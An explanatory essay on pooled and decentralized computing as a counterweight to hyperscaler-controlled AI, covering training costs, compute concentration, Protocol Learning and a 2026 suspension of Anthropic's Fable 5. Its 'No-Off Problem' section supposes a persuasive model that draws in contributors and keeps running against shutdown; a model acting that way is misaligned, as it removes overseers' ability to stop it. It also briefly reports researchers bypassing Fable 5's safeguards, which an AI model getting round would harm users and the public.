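# Volunteer and decentralized computing as a counterweight to centralized AI

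## What pooled computing is, and what it would have to counter

Pooled computing combines machines that belong to many different owners to work on one task. In artificial intelligence, the task is usually training or running a large language model. Some owners lend their machines for free, as people did for the protein-simulation project Folding@home, while others expect payment. The idea is decades old, but more than a few startups have used it to train language models over the ordinary internet only since about 2024.

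Much of the interest in pooled computing comes from worry about who controls AI. The strongest models run on chips in the data centers of a few very large companies, known as "hyperscalers". *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists the movement's aims as wider access to AI, open innovation and "a counterbalance to the hyperscalers' dominance". Some governments instead buy computers themselves and let researchers use them. How far any of these efforts can go depends a good deal on the fact that machines have to exchange enormous amounts of data during training.

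### How training works

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, plus a fixed recipe for combining them with a stretch of text to give a probability for every word that might come next. (Strictly, the unit is the token, a word or a piece of one.) The numbers start out random and the guesses worthless. Training is a loop that improves them bit by bit:

1. Draw a batch of text from the training data.
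2. Run the batch through the model and measure the error, which is large when the model gave little probability to the word that actually followed.
3. Work backwards through the model to find, for every parameter, the small change that would reduce the error. The full list of those changes is the gradient.
4. Change all the parameters slightly in that direction, then start again with a new batch.

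These steps are hard because of the quantities involved. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI puts the model's batches at 63 million tokens, which means about 235,000 repetitions of the training loop. Each repetition produces a gradient with one number for each parameter, or about 2.7 terabytes at 32 bits per number.

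Pre-training runs this loop over a vast store of text. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model on its own output. In the version Epoch AI describes, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt against the others, and the update makes the better attempts more likely. Inference means running the finished model to get answers, with no gradient or update.

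Inference is by far the easiest of these to distribute. Different users' questions can go to separate machines that don't need to communicate, as long as each machine can hold the model, which no ordinary home computer can do for the largest models. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is also inference, because the model has to generate attempts at a task, and only the update requires heavy data exchange. Kryś and colleagues consider this later stage of training particularly well suited to distributed machines.

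Pre-training is a smaller part of AI computing than it used to be, so pooled computing's value as a counterweight depends only partly on whether it could pre-train a giant model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing when models are used.

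### Why the chips exchange data constantly

A single chip would need centuries for a large pre-training run, so developers divide the work among many chips. The simplest method is data parallelism, which Google's tutorial *Scale JAX training across multiple GPUs* describes step by step. Every chip gets a full copy of the parameters and a different slice of the batch, and computes the gradient for its slice. The chips then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update and their copies stay identical. They do this at the end of every step, which would be about 235,000 times in a run like DeepSeek-V3's.

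That is not enough for big models, which do not fit in one chip's memory. Engineers also have to split the model itself, either by placing successive layers on different chips or by dividing the arithmetic inside a layer. Intermediate results then have to cross between chips many times within each step. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips using four kinds of splitting at once, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the startup Pluralis Research on training over the internet.

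Companies design their data centers around this traffic. According to Avraham and colleagues, chips inside one server exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes per second, while links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second with delays of a few microseconds. They expect participants on the internet to have connections of hundreds of megabits (tens of megabytes) per second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. A home connection is therefore roughly a thousand times slower than a link between servers, and the gap in delay is even larger.

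The chips in a training run also work in lockstep. A step cannot finish until every chip has done its part, so one slow or broken chip stalls the run. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly from faults in the chips or their memory. Meta could replace a faulty chip with an identical one and restart from a saved copy. Nobody can do that with a machine in a stranger's house, and its owner may switch it off at any moment.

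### Who owns the machines and who runs the job

Today, a single company usually decides what to train and runs the training in data centers, on chips it owns or rents from another large firm. When one site cannot supply enough electricity, the company may spread a training run over several, which is called multi-site training. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. They name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models that OpenAI and Google trained across several data centers.

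In volunteer computing, people lend a shared project spare time on their computers without pay. Thousands of people own the machines, but a single group of organizers usually hands out the tasks and collects the results.

Paid open networks also combine computers with many different owners, but they reward contributors. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model on such a network, with a mechanism called Gauntlet that rewarded participants for the computing they contributed. The network was "permissionless", meaning that anyone who met the technical requirements could join or leave. Earlier training runs over the internet had relied on "whitelisted" people and firms, which the organizers approved beforehand. Software rules handle much of the coordination, but people still have to write them. By mid-2025, the most prominent startups in decentralized training had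 raised about $145 million, according to Kryś and colleagues.

Governments' remedy is public compute, in which a public body pays for the machines, opens them to researchers or citizens, and decides who gets time on them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI collectively, treats the American and European programs as proof that large-scale public provision exists, but finds that both are still far from letting users govern the machines.

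Projects do not always fit neatly into the volunteer or paid category. Pluralis Research trained a model in 2026 on machines from anyone who wanted to join, plus a few of its own. It hopes that contributors to such models will keep the value of what they make, which is neither charity nor a wage. "Pooled compute" covers both volunteer and paid networks. Public compute is separate because its machines usually have one owner, but it is also a response to concerns about centralized AI.

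### "Distributed" and "decentralized"

Kryś and colleagues sort training runs by how many parties contribute machines and in how many places the machines stand:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3 (xAI) | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Many parties | ? | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect and contributors) |

One proposed terminology uses "distributed" for one party with many locations and "decentralised" for many parties with many locations. The startup Prime Intellect, for example, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on other people's machines on several continents. The proposal has only a question mark for many parties with one location, though a supercomputer that several governments bought together might fit.

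Few writers keep to this. Epoch AI uses "decentralized" both for a hyperscaler's linked data centers and for home computers on the internet. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), does the same and then has to separate "organizational" from "community-driven" decentralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the broadest definition. It groups "distributed compute" with decentralized training and defines them as multiple processors, servers or data centers working together, which covers every frontier model. It then says these techniques reduce many AI projects' dependence on large, centralized infrastructure.

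That may be right for pooled machines, but nearly the opposite is true of multi-site training. A company that links several of its own sites can train a larger model than the power supply at any one of them would allow, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to reinforce the leaders' dominance. A headline about a breakthrough in "distributed training" could therefore be good news for the hyperscalers, their would-be rivals, or both.

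Their own definition also has a problem. It requires that there be no central coordinating entity, and they concede that no training protocol has fully achieved this. Read strictly, it would exclude INTELLECT-1. Ownership is easier to check than coordination, so it is a better way to separate decentralized training from multi-site training. Decentralized training uses machines that belong to many independent parties and communicate over the ordinary internet to train one model, whoever coordinates them. Multi-site training stays under a single company's control.

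### How concentrated the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. These estimates are based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and they count each chip at its peak speed, which it may not reach in real work, but a fair amount of error would not change the rough picture.

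OpenAI and Anthropic, however, rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so even developers of some of the strongest models can depend on a hyperscaler about as heavily as a university does. The central estimates in Epoch AI's count of users add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for the five leading developers at the end of 2025, roughly 30% of the world total implied by Google's share. Much of the remainder serves other cloud customers, or ranks advertisements and search results. The chips are also concentrated geographically. Of the computing power delivered since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the US government has jurisdiction over most of it.

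### Four tests of a counterweight

Against all this, "counterweight" could mean several things, and it is easy to argue about pooled computing at length without noticing that the two sides have different ones in mind. Four are worth keeping apart:

1. Pooled or public machines train a model that matches the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time.
2. They train open models, with weights that anyone may download and run, that are useful despite being some distance behind the frontier.
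3. They keep capable AI within people's reach after a company or a government withdraws it.
4. The people who contribute get a real say over the model: what goes into it, who may use it, and what becomes of any income.

To match the frontier, pooled computing would have to supply as much computing as the leading companies use, and that amount keeps growing. At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing behind the biggest frontier models. Training useful open models is easier, but they would have to compete with the models companies already give away. A pooled model weaker than a free corporate one adds little, except as insurance in case companies stop releasing theirs. Kryś and colleagues think decentralized training would matter more if that happened.

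Keeping access to a model after it is withdrawn mostly requires inference. It may not require pooled training, because people could use weights that somebody downloaded before the withdrawal if they had machines to run them on. But Kryś and colleagues note that running an open model for large numbers of people still takes specialized chips, which are typically in centralized clusters and priced beyond what most people and organizations can afford.

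Open weights do not give people a say over the model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* calls them "a necessary but insufficient condition" for a model that its community governs, because the data, computing and documentation behind it can stay closed. Someone who downloads the weights can alter their own copy, but has no vote on what the developers train next.

A project can pass one of these tests and fail the rest. A government supercomputer could produce a good open model while its users have no voice in how it is run. A volunteer network that only runs other people's models might preserve access through a shutdown but never train anything. Passing one test can also make it harder to pass another, as in the Pluralis project. Avraham and colleagues divide the model so that no participant ever holds all of it, and they aim to make the weights impossible to extract so that the value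 stays with the contributors. This is a serious attempt at shared ownership, but a model that nobody can download is not open. The design also doesn't guarantee contributors a say over the model, because every newcomer has to pass through a single gatekeeper program, the Authorizer.

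## The case for pooled compute

The strongest advocates of pooled compute are mostly people who build it or invest in it. Pluralis Research and Covenant AI have set out their reasons in technical papers, and Nous Research, a startup with a training network called Psyche, has done so on its website. They disagree about important things, such as whether to give a finished model away, but together their arguments come to something like this:

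1. A great deal of hardware that could train AI sits outside the big data centers.
2. Training methods that need little communication can put that hardware to work over ordinary internet connections.
3. If anyone can contribute a machine, the project doesn't need one rich owner.
4. No single company can switch off a model that many people train and run, or raise its price.

If all four hold, pooled compute can offset the power of the few companies that own most of the chips.

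On the hardware, Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis point to the chips that universities, independent researchers and individuals already own. Alexander Long, who founded the company, thinks people underrate consumer machines. Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, notes that Apple's M3 Max laptop chip supports 128 gigabytes of memory, against 80 on an Nvidia H100, and draws about 100 watts against 700. (It also reads that memory about eight times more slowly, and is far behind in raw arithmetic.)

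Long uses Bitcoin as evidence that a network could get big enough. Bitcoin miners, who run computers in return for newly issued coins, used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. Mining machines do no floating-point arithmetic and so could not train a model, but they show how much hardware payment can attract. The comparison is also dated. Google's chips at the end of 2025, some 5 million H100-equivalents, would draw about 3.5 gigawatts at the H100's rating, which reduces Bitcoin's lead from a factor of about seventy to about five.

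The claim about training methods now looks much stronger. Long (2025) recalls in *A Third Path* that when he started Pluralis in December 2023, all but one of the researchers he talked to disagreed with him. Covenant AI has since trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, and Pluralis an 8.6-billion-parameter one, so the methods work at those sizes.

Open participation is partly a response to the usual alternative, asking for a grant. About 1,000 researchers from more than 70 countries designed the language model BLOOM, for example, and its final training run took 117 days and cost about €3 million. Long (2024) objects in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that whoever awards the computing can dictate the research. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* proposes using "underutilized hardware" instead, coordinated through a blockchain (a ledger that many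 computers maintain jointly). How open this is in practice depends on the entry requirements. Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips. About 20 participants did, according to Clark (2026) in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders. This is better than having a single owner, but the hardware requirement still excludes most of the general public.

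The political case depends mostly on the last premise. In Downes's summary, Quesnelle of Nous Research considers a tiny elite that controls what billions of people see and hear a bigger threat than rogue superintelligence. Long draws an analogy to Standard Oil, which held a monopoly even as kerosene fell from 26 cents a gallon to 5, so on this view low AI prices don't prove that the market is competitive.

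When no company can withdraw a model, none can stop it from doing harm either. Long calls this the core risk of his own proposal in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), because a dangerous model would keep running until enough participants disconnected their machines at about the same time, giving up income to do so. He still expects open training methods and shared governance to make such models safer overall than corporate ones.

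### Who pays: Protocol Learning

Long does not think volunteers can do this, because training costs them money they have no way of getting back. He also does not expect companies to keep giving away models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Two years later, the record is mixed. Jake Brukhman, founder of the crypto investment firm CoinFund, reports in *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an essay for Fair Observer, that the Chinese company Alibaba has released three closed models in a row. He also reports that Kimi K3, an open model from another Chinese company, Moonshot, beat the best American models on key benchmarks.

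Paying contributors a fixed rate creates two problems. Somebody has to raise the money beforehand, so the project depends on a rich owner again. Contributors also have no reason to care whether the model is any good, and may submit low-effort work if it gets past the checks.

Long's alternative is Protocol Learning, in which contributors earn a share of the model in proportion to the computing they provide. The share takes the form of single-use credentials, which people need to query the model. A contributor can sell a credential, and once the buyer has used it, the network issues the contributor a new one to sell. Contributors therefore earn money only as long as people use the model.

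This gives contributors a common interest in quality, but each contributor's incentive is weak. Someone who owns a thousandth of the model and submits junk avoids all the work and bears only a thousandth of the damage. Long accepts that the network would still have to check what people send.

### Keeping the model from its own trainers

A single complete copy of the model would make credentials worthless, because its holder could run it more cheaply in a data center. Protocol Learning therefore cuts the model into consecutive blocks of layers, called stages, and each participant holds only one.

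That doesn't stop a patient thief, who can leave and rejoin under new names until they have collected every stage. (Posing as many participants is called a Sybil attack.) Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, describe a defense that makes old pieces useless:

1. One stage generates a random matrix M and its inverse, and shares them with the next stage.
2. The first stage multiplies the weights at its output, V, by M. Its neighbor multiplies the weights at its input, U, by M⁻¹.
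3. Both discard M, and at regular intervals they repeat the procedure with a new one.

Since (VM)(M⁻¹U) = VU, the model's answers don't change. But stages from different times carry matrices that don't cancel, and together they produce nonsense.

A thief can still combine stages from neighboring intervals, so they would need to collect every stage within three consecutive intervals. If they control a fraction p of the machines and keep trying for T intervals, their chance of success is roughly (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where S is the number of stages in the model and R is the number of copies of each. With one machine in a thousand, 20 stages, ten copies of each and 10,000 intervals, that is less than one in a trillion trillion. Without the defense, the thief would almost certainly succeed. The estimate is valid only when 3pR is well below 1. The scheme also requires most participants to be honest.

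Long and colleagues tried this on two small open models, the larger with about a billion parameters. After 10,000 rounds of scrambling, the models' predictions had barely changed. A model assembled from mismatched stages did about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it into a working model took about 60% of the computing needed to start from scratch, so theft by this route would still take substantial computing. But the experiments were simulations on single machines, and they did not test the other obvious route, training an imitation on the model's answers, which any paying customer could try.

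### Shared ownership against open weights

Covenant AI, by contrast, published its model's weights under an Apache license, so anyone may download, alter or sell the model. Participants earned rewards during training through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own traded token, TAO. They have no claim on what others do with the model now.

A share in a protocol model has value because the network can turn away people who haven't paid. With open weights nobody can be turned away, so it is hard to see how one model could have both open weights and valuable shares. Long calls the hidden weights a "single compromise" and argues that open code, data and training choices matter more, because they let outsiders check that nobody has poisoned the model. That is a fair point about trust, since open weights can come with closed data.

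A protocol model does much less for access. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own machines for as long as they like. A protocol model works only while enough participants stay online, and only for people who can afford a credential, although no single firm would set the price. Long and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not inspect the weights or disable them, which rules out some safety evaluations and could shelter people who run harmful services.

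### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The example that supporters of pooled compute now cite most is an export-control directive the US government sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. Three days earlier, the company had released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

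Anthropic could not reliably check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a test message every minute that evening and got his first error at 9:59.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities.

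Access returned in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 came back worldwide on July 1, about two and a half weeks after the shutdown. Its new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Subscribers could use Fable 5 within their plans until July 7 and then needed usage credits.

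### What follows from the shutdown

Brukhman drew the supporters' conclusion the next day, writing that the world has enough ordinary graphics chips "to compete on the frontier". He named Prime Intellect, Pluralis, Nous Research and Covenant among the teams working on it (Stephanie, *CoinFund founder says Anthropic order proves AI control risk*).

He is right about the danger. Customers lost a model within hours over a dispute that had nothing to do with them. Depending on one government is a risk too, not just depending on one firm. Moving to another American company might not have helped much, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

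The shutdown provides almost no evidence about whether pooled compute could have supplied a substitute. Goertzel argues for decentralized AI in *The Anthropic Fable Farce* and calls the week about as close to a controlled experiment as real life offers, but there was no pooled model of similar ability to compare with Fable 5. Clark describes Covenant AI's model as one that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024. He works for a competitor, but his assessment fits Covenant AI's own paper, which compares the model mainly with Llama 2, from 2023, and another model of similar size.

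The substitutes that existed came from companies. Willison received an error message with instructions to use Claude Opus 4.8, which the directive did not affect. People who wanted independence from Anthropic could use open-weight models, which the security expert Bruce Schneier put less than a year behind the frontier, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). In The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*, Brukhman himself cites the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which were also trained by companies, as proof of demand. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, a government cannot recall it, whether a company or volunteers trained it.

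Pooled machines might still be useful for running such models. Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto venture firm Dragonfly told The Defiant that he expects crypto to make this narrower contribution by providing private, cheap access to existing open models. Pooled training can itself depend on a single supplier. Participants in Covenant AI's run exchanged all their updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company, so one order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the training until the organizers found another host.

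### Who stands to gain

Many of the people who drew the larger conclusion had a financial stake in it. TAO rose roughly 39% in the days after the shutdown before giving up much of the gain, The Defiant reported. TAO Daily's *The US Export Control on Fable 5 and Mythos* presented the directive as a reason to be optimistic about Bittensor, the network Covenant AI had built its business on. Illia Polosukhin, who called the order a very bad precedent, co-founded NEAR, which has its own token and sells private AI services. Erik Voorhees founded the AI app Venice, which also has a token, and cited the shutdown as the reason for building it.

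CoinFund co-led a $7.6 million investment in Pluralis. Brukhman discloses in the essay that the firm holds investments in decentralized AI. Brukhman also writes that Pluralis trained its model on "thousands" of graphics chips, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes. The investment firm Paradigm put $50 million into Nous Research at a token valuation of $1 billion, according to Coinlive.

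Having a stake in the technology does not make its advocates' argument wrong, and people without one seldom spend years building it. But it does make doubts from inside the industry more telling. Qureshi, a professional crypto investor, says the economics do not yet support training frontier models on scattered machines. Jesus Rodriguez, who founded a crypto data firm, told The Defiant that the gap between decentralized and centralized models "has widened and not shortened".

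## Three opposing views

Some people who doubt pooled compute think it can't catch up with the big companies, others think it doesn't have to, and others fear that it will.

### Data centers will keep the lead

If a startup finds a better way to train models over slow connections, companies with fast connections can use it too. Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to quickly adopt any such method that improves on what they have. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a training method that works on scattered machines adapts easily to a single cluster, but methods that need heavy communication run only on a single cluster.

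This asymmetry limits what clever methods can do for pooled compute, but they can still narrow the gap. Some methods cut the traffic between nodes by a factor of 500, which can make an otherwise useless home connection usable but helps a company with plenty of fiber very little. They can't put pooled machines ahead for long, because any company that fell behind could copy them.

Large companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta have also published significant research on decentralized training, and Epoch AI says one motive is to reuse older chips and cope with faults. Companies can also buy better networks to link distant sites. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometers of private fiber. Neighboring sites would exchange data at 6 petabits per second, about 100 million times the typical upload speed of a home connection. The network would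 cost around $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers, and training would take at most 5% longer.

Long also notes the asymmetry, writing that a data center can join a pooled network but the network's machines can't contribute to a data center's run. In Protocol Learning, ownership depends on how much computing each party supplies, so a hyperscaler that joined could end up owning much of the model.

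Training over slow connections also wastes computing. In the most common method, each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging results, and the copies drift apart. Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster (8^4.4 ≈ 10,000 and 1.5^4.4 ≈ 6), though this is a long extrapolation from eight nodes. By the same rule, a company with ten sites would need about 1.6 times as much, but it can avoid this method by connecting its sites with private fiber.

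People who expect data centers to prevail used to focus more on internet speed. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, says in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training runs. In its December 2025 review, Epoch AI is more optimistic about speed but doubts that pooled networks will gather enough computing power this decade.

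### Costs beyond the training run

A volunteer network that matched the leading developers' largest training runs would still lack most of the computing those developers use for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total, mostly on experiments, synthetic training data and models it never released. A pooled network with enough computing for one large run but no experiments would have to get the design right the first time.

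These are shares of money, however. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending. Some of the other work also suits pooled machines better than the final run does. Generating synthetic data, for example, splits easily into separate jobs.

Developers also pay for a great deal besides computing:

| Company and period | Computing | Everything else |
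|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) | 70% | 30% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 53% | 47% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 57% | 43% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 62% | 38% |

The 2025 shares follow from a breakdown by Epoch AI, which relied on press reports for Anthropic and on stock-market filings for MiniMax and Z.ai. Staff accounted for 15% of costs at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's October prospectus. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company had revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. About $8 billion of that was not for computing.

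Some of the $8 billion was share-based pay. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes that pay and several other items. On that basis, non-computing costs fall to about 39% of the total. Those costs cover people who sell the product as well as people who build it, and a volunteer project would need fewer salespeople. But even with free chips, it would still need expensive researchers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on staff pay from August to December 2025, compared with $4 billion on the computing that served its users.

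A project that follows the leaders can skip some of these costs by reading their publications, training on their models' answers, or just learning that something is possible. Denain and Wu expected such followers to spend a larger share on final runs, but they call the evidence inconclusive because MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't. Pooled compute may even have an advantage in data. Kryś and colleagues think people might let a model learn from private records, such as conversations or car sensor readings, if the records never left their own machines.

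Spending on centralized AI is still hard to match. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the $145 million that the leading decentralized startups had raised by mid-2025 would last about a day and a half. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and that about $448 billion of its commitments fall before the end of 2030.

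Anthropic needs customer demand to keep this up. Tully counts $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel even if it has no use for the capacity. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. A fall in demand would hurt Anthropic badly, but it would not by itself give pooled networks more chips.

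### The frontier is the wrong target

Spreading the power of AI more widely may not require a frontier model. For *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives, and mapped nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working systems exist everywhere else. They write that the alternatives "do not depend on matching the frontier". The systems do exist, though people who have built them are likely to be optimistic about them.

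On this view, most of what people want from AI doesn't require the best model. Anyone with a good enough computer can download an open model today, alter it and keep it. Researchers who need more can apply for time on a public supercomputer. Neither group has to wait until someone works out how to train a giant model on volunteers' computers.

Two of Long's own worries support this. He fears that AI tutors built on a handful of corporate models would shape how students think about contested questions (his example is whether oligopolies are bad). He also fears that smaller countries would use models developed elsewhere and have little influence over their design. A school system or a ministry could do much to solve either problem by adapting an open model, even one a year behind the frontier.

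Another argument is about efficiency. If Epoch AI's extrapolation is right, a government could train as good a model with about 1,700 machines in one building as with 10,000 similar machines scattered across the internet. So anyone buying new hardware should put it in one place. Pooling makes sense mainly for machines that people already own and aren't using, so the case for it depends on how many of those there are.

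But most of the good open models come from companies, which can stop releasing them at any time, and Long expects that they will. Downloaded copies would keep working but slowly fall behind, and somebody would have to train replacements. Public supercomputers could do that only if governments made them large enough.

A weaker model is also a poor substitute where people compete. A hospital security team defending its network with last year's model is at a disadvantage against an attacker using this year's. Only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos 5 for this kind of defensive work.

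### Nobody to switch it off

The people most worried about pooled compute are those who think it might succeed. When the US government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, it sent a directive to one company, and the model was gone that evening. Supporters of pooled compute see this single point of control as the problem, while people who worry about dangerous models see it as a safeguard they would like to keep.

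Open weights already weaken that safeguard, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. Kryś and colleagues think the damage is limited, because the authorities can still intervene at the data centers that large-scale use requires. A true peer-to-peer network, in which the nodes coordinate directly with one another, could remove even that point of control. Because home computers come and go, such a network has to reorganize and keep running when machines fail. The same ability can keep it running when the authorities order many machines removed.

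Long set out the argument in 2024 and named it the "No-Off Problem". It has four steps:

1. A small number of people can cut the power to a data center. A pooled model keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold it.
2. Contributors earn more when the model is better. A very capable model therefore gives them a strong reason to stay, and gives newcomers a reason to replace anyone who leaves.
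3. A model that can influence people could draw more of them in. It would not need to be self-aware, only persuasive, and its safety training would have to have failed or its makers would have to have wanted this.
4. To stop it, a large number of strangers would have to disconnect within a short time, against their own financial interest.

Very few machines might be enough to keep a model running. If a network splits the model into 20 stages, 20 machines that each hold a different stage could run a copy after thousands of others had left.

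Long describes one way to stop a decentralized training run in an emergency. Outsiders could join the run and keep sending bad gradients until they had ruined the model, at great expense. This works only during training, and only if the network checks contributions imperfectly, so better protection against cheating leaves fewer ways to stop the network. If checks took little computation and were nearly perfect, Long writes, people might have to disrupt the communications infrastructure itself.

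He still thinks Protocol Learning would reduce the overall danger, for three reasons. Its training recipe would be public. Nobody could strip out the safeguards in private, because nobody would have a full copy of the weights. And companies would have less reason to race each other once it was clear that cooperation produced better models. Preventing private tampering would be a real advantage over open weights. The argument about racing is much weaker, because it assumes that the pooled network has outgrown every company, and until then it is one more competitor. Nobody could tell from a public recipe how the finished model will behave, either.

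No such network exists today. Pluralis has its gatekeeper program, and Covenant AI's participants depended on one storage company, so somebody could have interrupted either run. But full decentralization is the stated goal of some of these projects, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to the problem among the people pursuing that goal.

Kryś and colleagues take no side on whether decentralization is good. They recommend judging it by its marginal risk, the harm it would add beyond what people can already do with existing technology. If pooled models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve, they think governments may not need to intervene. So people who expect data centers to keep a long lead have less reason to fear pooled models, though weaker models can still cause harm.

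### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about facts and others about values, but evidence could shift most of them. The last two columns list findings that should change each side's mind, given its own arguments.

| Point | The disagreement | What should move supporters of pooled compute | What should move their opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Supporters expect payment to attract far more machines than goodwill has. People who bet on data centers expect too few to matter. | Networks that pay well and stay small | Many thousands of useful machines that stay for months |
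| Bandwidth | Supporters think new methods have largely solved the problem. Opponents point to the computing that those methods waste. | Waste that climbs steeply as nodes join | A run on thousands of nodes that wastes little |
| Compute gap | Supporters expect pooled networks to catch up. People who bet on data centers expect the companies' spending to prevent it. | Several years in which the gap does not shrink | A pooled run as large as the leaders' latest |
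| Trust | Supporters think random checks and forfeited deposits can deter cheats. A company that owns all its machines has less need of either. | A paid run that saboteurs spoil unnoticed | An open, paid run that withstands a determined attack |
| Need to match the frontier | Long wants to train models larger than any company's. People who prefer open weights and public machines think lesser models are enough. | Company models that stay good, free and open | Companies that stop releasing weights, with no public replacement |
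| Control | Supporters expect contributors to share it. Opponents expect large chip owners to dominate, or nobody to answer for the model. | A few parties that hold most of the machines or votes | Contributors who overrule the founders, or promptly shut down a harmful model |
| Regulation | Supporters want models that no single government can withdraw. People who fear dispersal want someone whom a government can order to stop. | Serious harm from a model that nobody could stop | Capable pooled models that do no more harm over several years than corporate ones |

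## How many people lend their computers, and for how long

Supporters of pooled compute expect that paying people will bring in far more machines than volunteering has. Paying people to help train models is new, but people have been lending their computers for free since the 1990s, so there is a long record of how much computing power volunteers can supply.

Sign-ups, active users and computing power are easy to confuse. Sign-ups include everyone who ever registered with a project, even if they left the next day. Active users are those who have returned some work recently, which can mean one task in a week. Computing power depends on how many machines are running at a given moment and how fast they are.

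### SETI@home and BOINC

SETI@home, conceived in 1995, asked the public to help search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. The Planetary Society's *Searching for E.T. and the Cure for Cancer* recounts that most personal computers used only a fraction of their capacity and spent much of their time running screensavers. The founders wanted to use that spare capacity.

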